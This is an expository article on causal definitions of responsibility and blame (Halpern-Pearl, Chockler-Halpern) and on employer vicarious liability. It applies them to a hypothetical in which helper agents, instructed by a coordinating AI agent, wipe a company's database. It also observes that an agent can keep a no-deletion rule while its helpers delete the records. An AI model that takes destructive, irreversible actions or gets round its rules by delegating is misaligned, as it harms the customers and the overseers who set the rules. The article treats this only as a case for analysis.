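# Causal definitions of responsibility and blame as tests for attributing outcomes to AI agents

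## Causal models and the scope-of-employment test

Causal definitions of responsibility and blame are mathematical rules for determining who or what caused an outcome, and to what degree. An analyst represents the case as a set of variables and equations, then calculates a verdict or a number for each participant. Computer scientists have published such definitions since the early 2000s, at first with examples about elections, firing squads and forest fires, and now also apply them to AI systems.

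For AI systems, the difficulty is that a rule about an agent's own conduct can leave out what other agents do for it. Suppose a coordinating agent gives work to helpers, which are agents it creates, hires or instructs. The coordinating agent's rule is that it must not delete customer records. If a helper deletes them, the coordinating agent has still kept its rule. Writing the rule into the agent's objective (the quantity that its training or planning maximizes) doesn't help, because a penalty for each record the agent itself deletes is zero when a helper deletes them. Such teams are already routine for heavy users and less so for others. Cursor (2026), which makes a coding tool, reported that 81% of power users and 15% of the median band used subagents on June 29, 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex manage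 three or more agents at once at some point each week.

Like an AI agent that uses helpers, an employer can get things done through others, and courts have long had to decide when to hold the employer responsible. They judge whether the worker acted within the scope of the job. Causal definitions might replace that judgment with a calculation. They might also be built into an AI agent's objective, so that it counts what the agent's helpers bring about. Both ideas depend on what the legal test involves and on what a causal model can express.

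### What a court decides

Vicarious liability makes one party, most often an employer, legally liable for another's wrong without any fault of its own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes American common law about people who act for others. Under its rule, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. Employees act within that scope when they perform work the employer assigned or engage in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act is outside the scope when it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. English judges drew a similar line in the nineteenth century in Joel v Morison, a case about a cart driver's detour.

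Vicarious liability does not depend on whether the employer was careful. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, an online teaching text, distinguishes it from liability for negligent hiring, training or supervision, where the employer itself was careless. A claimant has to prove only that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed the wrong within the scope of employment. A haulage firm that chose its driver well, trained the driver and forbade speeding may still have to pay for a crash on a delivery.

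However close the case, the employer is liable for the wrong if the act was within the scope of employment and owes nothing on this ground if it was not. The reasoning behind that result is much less clear-cut, as a recent English case shows. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the Jehovah's Witness organisation was vicariously liable for a rape that one of its elders committed in 1990. The victim, Mrs B, attended the same congregation and was a close friend of the elder.

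English courts take such a claim in two stages. They first ask whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or something akin to it. The justices held that it was, because the elder did work the organisation assigned him, his duties were integral to its aims, it had procedures for appointing and removing elders, and his role was part of a hierarchy. Courts then ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with the wrongdoer's authorised activities that it can fairly and properly be regarded as done in the course of employment. The claim failed at this stage. The elder was not carrying out any of his duties at the time, and was mainly abusing his position as a friend whom Mrs B was trying to help. The attack was a shocking one-off, not an obvious progression from earlier events.

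The trial judge had awarded £62,000, and the Court of Appeal had upheld the award. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, finding that both had failed to set out the correct test and had considered the wrong factors. Each court held the organisation liable for either the whole sum or none of it.

These considerations have no fixed weights, and no list of them is complete. A note on *BXB* (2023) by barristers at Deka Chambers begins with Lord Dyson's 2016 remark that to look for certainty and precision in vicarious liability is "a quest for a chimaera", and adds that the issue had gone to the Supreme Court three times since.

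### Structural causal models and the but-for test

The formal work begins with a simpler relation, one event causing another. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, reviews that work as it relates to legal causation. He argues that the advantage of a formal model is that it reduces ambiguity, because nobody has to interpret an English phrase such as "sufficient condition" before deciding a case.

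A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the others. Suppose two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Let A1 be 1 if the first arsonist drops a match and 0 if not, let A2 do the same for the second arsonist, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. The equation for the fire is

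F = max(A1, A2),

so that F is 1 as soon as either A1 or A2 is. If the wood were so damp that it took both matches, the equation would be F = min(A1, A2). The arsonists' motives, the dryness of the wood and the oxygen in the air can stay in the background, as variables whose values come from outside the model. A particular setting of those background variables is a context. In models without feedback loops, which are the only kind at issue here, the context and the equations together fix everything that happens.

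The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. If a volcano sets the forest alight, F becomes 1, but this does not imply that anyone dropped a match. This direction makes it possible to answer "what if" questions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value, then recalculating with every other equation unchanged. A1 ← 0 stands for the intervention in which the first arsonist drops no match, whatever the context would otherwise have led that person to do.

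Halpern defines causes using a model that already contains causal knowledge, which may look circular. He replies that the model's equations express only the effects of interventions and leave open which events caused a particular outcome. For example, the equations for the forest are the same whether or not anyone drops a match that day.

Interventions give the lawyer's but-for test an exact form. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and there is some other value x′ such that, after X ← x′, the outcome does not happen. Each dropped match is a but-for cause of the forest fire when the fire needs both, but neither is when one match is enough, because the second match still burns the forest after A1 ← 0 and the first still burns it after A2 ← 0.

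The test fails in a similar way when one sufficient cause takes effect before another. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which dates back to 2001, gives the example of two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, many juries would call fire A the actual cause, even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house otherwise. Halpern and Pearl use a modelling framework that Pearl developed, and they aim to define actual cause in a way that agrees with those juries.

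### The original Halpern-Pearl definition

The idea is to run the but-for test under altered circumstances. The first match did not make a difference as things stood, but it would have made one if the second arsonist had stayed at home. A setting of other variables under which one tests for dependence in this way is a contingency. Without limits on contingencies almost anything could pass as a cause, so most of the definition consists of limits. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions, which Halpern and Pearl label AC1 to AC3:

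- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** One can divide the model's variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and find an alternative value x′ for X and a setting w′ for W, such that (a) with X at x′ and W at w′, the outcome does not happen; and (b) with X back at x and W still at w′, the outcome does happen, even if one also returns any selection of the variables in Z to their actual values.
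- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in Z make up the causal process that leads from X to the outcome, and W contains the remaining variables. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) requires that the contingency not itself interfere with the process. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

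The standard test case is a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is also accurate, and would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering.

A coarse model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). It has the same form as the model of the forest with two sufficient matches, and under it both throws are causes. That is right if the rocks hit together but wrong if Suzy's hits first, and the coarse model represents both cases the same way. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). In this finer model, SH = ST, BH is 1 only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, and BS is 1 if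 either rock hits. Five settings of the finer model are enough to decide the case.

| Setting | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw fails the simple but-for test, because the bottle still shatters when only Billy throws. It passes AC2 under the contingency that Billy does not throw. If neither throws, the bottle survives, which meets part (a). If only Suzy throws, the bottle shatters, and it still shatters when SH and BH are reset to their actual values of 1 and 0, which meets part (b).

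For Billy's throw, the corresponding contingency is that Suzy does not throw. Part (a) is again satisfied, because the bottle survives when neither throws. Part (b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and Suzy does not, even when BH is set back to its actual value of 0. The last row of the table shows that the bottle stays intact in this case. Billy's throw therefore fails the test, as it does under every other division of the variables.

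In that last row, Billy throws at an unbroken bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern, who define degree of responsibility by the number of changes a contingency requires, point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that this contradicts the story's assumption that his aim is accurate. Halpern and Pearl also considered a version of the definition that admits only "allowable" settings. The equations do not determine which settings are allowable, so somebody has to decide.

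### Halpern's 2015 modification

Counterexamples to the original definition soon appeared. In one, from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads the first gun, B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead with the second. A's loading the gun should not count as a cause of the death, but under the original definition it does, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 to deal with this. In another example, a would-be assassin decides against poisoning a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Under both the original and 2005 definitions, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because it would have mattered if there had been poison.

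Both problems come from contingencies that set variables to values they did not actually have. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, rules such contingencies out. AC1 and AC3 stay the same, and AC2 now requires only that, for some set of variables W, the outcome does not happen when W is held at its actual values and X is changed to some x′. Part (b) is no longer necessary, because if W already has its actual values, returning X to x restores what happened.

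Under the new definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we take away her throw and hold BH at 0, its actual value. This is the setting in the last row of the table, which ruled out Billy's throw as a cause under the original definition. Billy's throw is still not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit, and holding variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on whether he throws. Loading the gun is not a cause either, because C actually fired.

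The modified definition has a drawback in cases with two sufficient causes. When either match is enough to burn the forest, holding other variables at their actual values never makes the fire depend on the first match alone. Both matches have to change to prevent the fire, so the cause is the pair, A1 = 1 together with A2 = 1, and each match is only "part of a cause". (Under the original definition, by contrast, AC3 always reduces a cause to a single event.) The bodyguard's antidote is likewise part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern grants that intuitions may differ on that example, and would add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. He sees merit in both treatments of the forest fire, since the earlier definitions make each arsonist a cause outright, while his modified one distinguishes a fire that needed both matches from a fire that needed only one.

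Halpern proves that the versions disagree only within limits. A but-for cause is a cause under all of them, and anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the earlier two. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one version is the "right" definition, and he aims to show usefulness instead.

### An instruction, two helpers and a data loss

The same machinery applies to a small team of AI agents. A coordinating agent sends an instruction to two helpers, each helper runs a command, and either command alone wipes a company's database. Four variables describe the case, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

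- I: the coordinating agent sends the instruction.
- H1: the first helper runs its command.
- H2: the second helper runs its command.
- L: the data loss occurs.

The context fixes I. The other equations are H1 = I, H2 = I and L = max(H1, H2), so each helper acts if and only if the instruction arrives, and the data are lost if either helper acts. In the actual case, all four variables are 1.

The instruction is a but-for cause of the loss, because if I is set to 0, neither helper acts and the database survives. I = 1 is therefore a cause under every version of the definition. As with the arsonists, neither helper's act is a but-for cause, because the other helper would have wiped the database alone. Under the original definition, each act is still a cause, because the loss depends on it in the contingency where the other helper does nothing. Under the 2015 definition, the two acts together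 are a cause, and each act is part of that cause.

These verdicts depend on the equations. Suppose the first helper would have run its command even without the instruction. Then I ← 0 would not save the data, so the coordinating agent's instruction is no longer a but-for cause, although the agent acted as before. Under a rule that counted only but-for causes, the agent would not be responsible. The instruction is still a cause under the original definition, because of the contingency in which the first helper stays idle.

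Causal verdicts also depend on the choice of variables. Halpern shows, for a forest fire with two sufficient causes, that adding variables for the mechanism (this cause alone, that cause alone, or both) turns each part of a cause into a full cause under his 2015 definition. The same is true of the helpers. If the model includes a variable that is 1 when only the second helper acts, and that variable is held at its actual value of 0, the loss depends on the first helper. Whoever draws the model decides whether to include such variables. Halpern regards this as a strength because people who agree on a definition can then argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do. In a dispute between an AI company and a customer over a lost database, much of the argument would therefore be about the model, before anyone applies the definition.

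### Causing and answering for

A causal model, however good, addresses only what caused the loss. Whether one party's act is attributed to another is a separate question, and causation and attribution can each hold without the other. In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the attacker's role as an elder was a but-for cause of Mrs B's continued friendship with him, and so of her being with him when he attacked her. It held that this was not enough to establish a close connection. Conversely, a claimant against an employer has to prove the employment relationship and a wrong within its scope, but not that anything the employer did caused the injury.

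The legal concept closest to a helper is the subagent. The American Law Institute defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for a principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Under this definition, the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The definition is about persons, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. "Responsible" also means something different here than in causal modelling, because the appointing agent answers for the subagent due to the appointment, whatever its own acts contributed to a particular harm.

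Two versions of the database story show the difference. In the first, the helpers were told to free up disk space and wiped the database as a quick way to do it. In the second, they were told to tidy some documentation, an instruction that happened to give them access to the database, and they wiped it for a purpose unrelated to the task. Both versions have the same four variables and equations, and in both the loss would not have occurred without the instruction. If the helpers were employees, an American court would probably treat the first wipe as part of the assigned work, but it could well find that the second belonged to an independent course of conduct.

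## Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all or nothing. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, the original Halpern-Pearl definition counts all eleven voters as causes of the victory. It also counts each of the six voters who chose the winner as a cause when the result is 6–5, although most people would say that a single vote mattered more in the close election. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern published a score, the degree of responsibility, that distinguishes the two cases. They also defined a degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed when it acted.

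### Counting the changes

An event that is not an actual cause of an outcome has degree of responsibility 0 for it. An event that is a cause has degree

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the event. The changes have to form a contingency that passes both parts of AC2, so an analyst cannot pick them freely. A but-for cause needs no changes, which makes k equal to 0 and the score 1. Any other cause scores somewhere between 0 and 1.

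The model of the elections has one variable for each voter and one for the winner. At 11–0, one voter switching sides only changes the result to 10–1. A voter's switch changes the winner only if five others have already switched, making it 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so those six voters have degree 1. The five who voted for Mr. G have degree 0 because they did not cause his rival's victory. At 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

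These scores measure how near an event came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The scores are not shares of a whole. In a 6–5 vote, the six winning voters' scores add up to 6, and in an 11–0 vote, the eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6. A court dividing £62,000 among several wrongdoers would need another rule to convert the scores into money.

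Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy. Suppose a specification requires that some condition eventually hold while a program runs. If the condition holds in only one of the system's states, that state has degree of responsibility 1 for meeting the specification. If it holds in three, each has degree 1/3, and the system still meets the specification when any two of them fail. Low scores are therefore desirable in a fault-tolerant system. They are less desirable when the outcome is a harm, because a wrongdoer's score falls whenever someone else was also doing enough to cause the harm.

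### How the choice of model changes the score

In the coarse model of the rock-throwing story, Suzy's throw has degree of responsibility 1/2 for the broken bottle, because one change (Billy does not throw) makes her throw decisive. In the finer model, which records whose rock hits, the degree is 1. The analyst can hold BT at 1 (Billy throws) and BH at 0 (his rock does not hit), and the bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw. These are the variables' actual values, so holding them there does not count as a change, and k is 0.

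If the analyst rules that contingency not allowable because Billy's accurate throw misses in it, the remaining contingency with the fewest changes is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's score drops back to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern think this restriction captures a significant intuition. But it also means that two people who agree on the whole story and every equation can still give Suzy scores that differ by a factor of two.

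The degree of responsibility also depends on how the modeller groups votes into variables. Suppose the modeller of the 11–0 election keeps one variable for the first voter and puts the other ten votes into a single variable whose value is a list. One change to that variable is now enough to make the first voter decisive, so that voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2, even though the election is the same. Similarly, two analysts could assign different degrees of responsibility to the same AI agent in a team if one gave every helper its own variable and the other used one variable for all the helpers.

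Options that nobody chose can affect who counts as a cause and how responsible they are. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, B's two supporters are not causes of A's victory. If a third candidate, C, is added and gets no votes, they become causes under the original definition. Had eight of A's supporters voted for C, the count would have been 9 for A, 8 for C and 2 for B, and one of B's supporters could have denied A the win by switching to C. Under the 2004 formula, adding C raises the degree of responsibility of each B supporter from 0 to 1/9, while each A supporter's is 1/8. It is hard to believe that people who voted against A are nearly as responsible for A's victory as people who voted for A.

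Halpern's 2015 definition removes that oddity because it only allows contingencies that keep other variables at their actual values. It needs a different way of calculating responsibility, which *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) provides. An event that is part of a cause has degree of responsibility 1/k, where k is now the smallest possible total of variables in the cause plus variables held fixed. In the 11–0 vote, the smallest cause is a set of six votes, so each voter still has 1/6. B's two supporters in Livengood's election go back to 0.

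Suzy's score is also more stable, at 1/2 in both models. In the coarse model, the cause consists of both throws. In the finer model, her throw is a cause by itself, but only with BH held at 0, so the total is again two. Unlike the 2004 definition, this one counts holding a variable at its actual value the same as changing it.

Recent work on faults in engineered systems uses different formulas for the degree of responsibility. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) counts both the variables in the cause and those in the contingency, as Alechina and her colleagues do. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) starts from a version that counts only the variables in the smallest cause. Comparing two published degrees of responsibility therefore requires first checking which formula produced each.

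### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility takes all the facts as known, including facts that the agent had no way to know. To define blame, Chockler and Halpern replace the actual facts with the agent's uncertainty. They call a model together with a context a situation. The agent considers several situations possible before it acts, and gives each a probability. Its degree of blame for an outcome is the expected degree of responsibility of its action:

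blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s),

where the sum runs over the situations s, Pr(s) is the probability of s, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility that the action would have in s. Because each situation includes a model, the agent can be unsure about how the world works as well as about what has happened in it.

A firing squad has ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

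An agent's degrees of responsibility and blame can differ so much that one is 0 and the other is 1. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0 if his shot kills. If he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets, his responsibility is 0 and his blame is 1.

Suzy's case uses fractional degrees of responsibility. Before she throws, she considers four situations equally likely.

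| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already shattered the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Both throw and Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/4 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 1/4 |

Her degree of blame is 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/8. If the analyst does not allow the contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses, the third situation contributes 1/8 instead of 1/4, and the total is 1/2. The degree of blame therefore depends on every choice made in scoring responsibility, and also on the choice of probabilities.

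An agent can also deserve blame for an outcome it did not cause. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause, because B's waste made no difference. But if B thought A was equally likely to dump 50 kilograms or 100, B's degree of blame is 1/2, because its waste would have been decisive if A had dumped 50.

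### Which beliefs count

A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies of the drug's side effects. The treatment was the only cause of death and has degree of responsibility 1. The doctor had never heard of the side effects. None of the situations the doctor considered possible contained a model in which the drug kills, so the doctor's degree of blame relative to those beliefs is 0.

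A lawyer for the family would argue that the doctor ought to have known. The medical literature documents the danger, and a doctor who had read it would have measured the patient's blood pressure before prescribing. The degree of blame is high when calculated from the beliefs such a doctor would have held. Both calculations use the same formula, so the lawyer has to win the argument about which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern leave that decision to the court.

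A third option is to use an agent's beliefs after the event. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with Joe, who sprays insecticide on his cornfield, and Glenn, who lives nearby. Spraying raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. In their model, 20% of people would catch a cold whether or not Joe sprays, 10% only if he does, and 70% in neither case. Before anyone falls ill, the chance that the spraying will give Glenn a cold is therefore 1/10, and if a cold costs $300, the expected damage is $30. Once Glenn has a cold, he must be among the 30% who catch colds when Joe sprays. The spraying causes a third of those colds, so Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3 and the expected damage is $100.

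Joe's action is the same in both calculations, but his blame more than tripled because of news that arrived after he acted. Counting that news may be right when deciding who should pay compensation for a harm. It is less suitable for judging a decision, since Joe could not have used the news when he decided. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have treated all three kinds of belief as relevant to responsibility: those the agent had, those it should have had, and those it has afterwards.

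If evaluators use an AI agent's actual beliefs, an agent that never checks what a command does can have a lower degree of blame than one that checks and runs it anyway. Using the beliefs that the agent should have had avoids this problem, but somebody then has to set a standard for what a careful agent would have checked, because the causal model does not contain one.

### Doubts about the score, and a weighted version

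Chockler and Halpern give examples in which their own definition seems too blunt. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has degree of responsibility 1. So does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, since each vote was decisive there too, though any of them could reasonably say that ninety-nine other people voted the same way. The score doesn't reflect this because it depends on how many people would have to act differently before the vote became decisive, not on how many had to act together to produce the outcome. Halpern was already working on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a way to divide a group's result among its members.

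Another example concerns amounts. A porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person has dumped 900 pounds of garbage on it and somebody else a further 100. Chockler and Halpern write that both people have degree of responsibility 1/2, whereas intuition assigns more to the one who dumped 900. They propose to give each variable a weight and to define the degree of responsibility of X = x as

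wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(X) is the weight of X, and wt(W) is the total weight of the other variables in the lightest contingency that works. With all weights equal to 1, this is meant to reduce to the original score.

The example does not quite fit the formula. With a limit of 999 pounds, neither load would have broken the porch alone, so each is a but-for cause, and both people score 1, not 1/2, under the original definition. They also score 1 under the weighted formula, because no other variable has to change, so wt(W) is 0 and the scores are 900/900 and 100/100. The weights make a difference only if the porch would break under either load alone. Then each person's contingency removes the other's load, and the scores are 900/1000 = 0.9 and 100/1000 = 0.1. So the formula distinguishes large contributions from small ones when either would be enough, but not when both are necessary,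 which is the case it was introduced for. It does not help with the 100–99 election either, for the same reason.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using weights to correct for grouping the voters. Only a weight of 5 restores the score of 1/6. A modeller who gave the group the more natural weight of 10, one for each voter in it, would get 1/11. The modeller can choose the right weight only by knowing that five of the ten votes needed to change, information that is lost when the voters are grouped.

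*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* defines a newer measure of responsibility, related to the weighted score. Instead of the size of the contribution, it takes into account how far an intervention departs from what actually happened. This suits variables such as speed or temperature, which can change by a little or a lot.

The definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, though Chockler and Halpern say that both seem necessary for moral judgments. In their sense, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether dropping the bombs was reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. They make a similar point about a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's responsibility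 is 1, and his blame may well be 0 because he did not think it possible that the gun would go off. But a model would have to include his motives and preferences to represent what he was trying to do.

### Scores for the instruction and the two helpers

The scores in the following table apply the 2004 paper's definition to the coordinating agent whose two helpers wiped a company's database. They are new calculations, since the paper does not cover AI agents.

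| Version of the case | Instruction | First helper | Second helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both helpers act only when told | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The second helper would have acted anyway | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both act only when told, and the first wipes the data before the second can | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first version, the loss depends on the instruction without any changes to the scenario, so the instruction scores 1. The loss depends on each helper's act only if the other helper does nothing. That is one change, so each act scores 1/2.

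In the second version, the outcome depends on the instruction only if the second helper stays idle. That is one change, so the instruction scores 1/2. The coordinating agent sent the same message and got the same result, but its score halved because of what another agent was disposed to do. With nine helpers that would have wiped the data anyway and one that waited to be told, the instruction would score 1/10. If none of the helpers had waited for the instruction, it would not have been a cause and would score 0.

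The third version, like the finer rock-throwing model, adds a variable, in this case for whether the second helper's command finds any data to destroy. Its actual value is 0, and holding it there makes the first helper's act decisive without counting as a change. The second helper's degree of responsibility is 0, even though its command was just as destructive as the first helper's. A company that sold the second helper would want this variable in the model, and the server's log might support including it.

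The count used by Alechina and her colleagues gives the same scores in the first two versions. In the third, the first helper scores 1/2 instead of 1 because the analyst has to hold one variable fixed. The instruction still scores 1, and the second helper still scores 0.

None of these scores depends on why the helpers wiped the database. The instruction scores 1 in both the disk-space and documentation stories, as long as the helpers would not have acted without it. Blame can partly distinguish the two stories. Suppose the coordinating agent thought there was a one in ten chance that helpers told to free up space would wipe the database, and a one in a thousand chance that helpers told to tidy documentation would. If in all those situations neither helper would have acted without the instruction, the agent's degree of blame is 0.1 in the first story and 0.001 in the second. The difference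 reflects how foreseeable the loss was. A court deciding scope of employment also asks whose purposes the act served, and foreseeability doesn't settle that, because a coordinating agent could foresee an act that served only the helper's purposes.

### What "computable" means here

Once an analyst has fixed the model, the context and (for blame) the probabilities, a program can compute the exact score by checking every contingency, since a finite model has finitely many. Two analysts who start from the same inputs will therefore get the same score, whereas two judges who apply the close-connection test to the same facts might reach different conclusions.

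Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as models grow, however. To score the instruction in the database case, an analyst can take each of the other three variables and let its equation set its value, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1. This gives 27 combinations, few enough to check by hand. A model with forty variables has 3³⁹ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, and part (b) of AC2 requires further checks on each promising one.

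Complexity theory helps show whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows only as a power of the input's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and no known method solves all cases of them quickly. Deciding whether an event is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has two possible values. In general models, whose variables can have more values, it is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, whose hardest problems researchers believe to be harder than those in NP. In general models the evidence is a contingency, and checking it requires confirming that the outcome still occurs under every way of resetting the other variables, which can itself be a huge search.

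| Original definition | Binary models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event a cause? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Degree of responsibility | FP^NP[log n]-complete | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n]-complete |
| Degree of blame | FP∥^NP-complete | FP∥^Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The symbols in the second row describe a fast computation that can also put about log n questions, where n is the size of the input, to an imaginary device called an oracle, which immediately answers any question in NP (or in Σ₂ᴾ). Each answer to a question such as "is the degree of responsibility at least 1/8?" halves the range of possible scores, so about ten questions are enough for a model with a thousand variables. Calculating the score is therefore not much harder than deciding whether there is a cause at all, which is already hard. Chockler and Halpern proved the result for general models. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a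 Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, 2008) gives the result for binary models and special cases that are easy enough for practical use. In the third row, the two strokes mean that the program can send all its questions to the oracle in parallel, because the questions about one situation do not depend on the answers for another.

Later versions of the definition changed some of these results. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) studies the version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005. Under that version a cause may consist of several events, so a program must also check that no smaller set of those events is enough. This makes deciding causation complete for a new complexity class, D₂ᴾ, which combines a Σ₂ᴾ problem with the complement of one. The paper's journal version reports that responsibility and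 blame are no harder to calculate than under the earlier definition.

Halpern's 2015 definition makes causation computationally easier to decide because it has no part (b) and so needs no second layer of search. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, even in general models. For causes made up of several events, the problem combines an NP search for a contingency with a check that the cause has no superfluous parts, and it is D₁ᴾ-complete.

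Determining the degree of responsibility does not become easier in the same way. Alechina and colleagues prove that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the 2015 definition, probably because the program has to search through all the sets of events that include the one in question and, for each, rule out every smaller set.

They also identify kinds of model for which the computation is easier. In a monotone model, no equation contains a "not", so switching one variable on never switches another off. Causation is then quick to decide, but computing the degree of responsibility is still NP-complete. In a conjunctive model, where every step needs all of its inputs, both are quick. The first two versions of the database case are monotone, but they are not conjunctive because either helper could destroy the data alone. The third version is not monotone, since the second helper's command destroys data only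 if the first helper's command has not run.

These results all concern the worst case, and a particular large model may be much easier to analyze. When exact calculation is infeasible, a program can estimate the answer instead. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) treats exact responsibility as intractable in practice and approximates it by random sampling.

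## Definitions that add cost, intention and knowledge

Chockler and Halpern's scores leave out the agent's intentions, its alternatives, and the cost to it of acting differently. A saboteur and an indifferent clerk who press the same button with the same expectations therefore get the same scores. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out these omissions and try to fix them by adding a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete way things could turn out, higher for those the agent prefers. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average utility over the situations the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities.

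### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

To find how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome, one compares it with an alternative a′. Let δ be the amount by which a raises the chance of the outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′)).

This is not enough by itself. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, yet few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a factor that shrinks as the alternative becomes more expensive:

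blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The cost c(a) includes effort, time, danger and emotional strain, all measured in utility. N is a number larger than any cost, and the larger N is, the less the costs matter. The overall blameworthiness of a is the highest value across all alternatives.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, because no alternative would have prevented them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The original example has no cost, but if pulling the lever also injured the agent, at a cost of 30 units, blameworthiness for the sixth death would fall to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56 with N = 100, or to 0.8 × 10/40 = 0.2 with N = 40. Halpern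 and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective", and two evaluators who agree on every fact of this case could differ by a factor of nearly three. Evaluators also choose whose probabilities to use, as they do for degree of blame.

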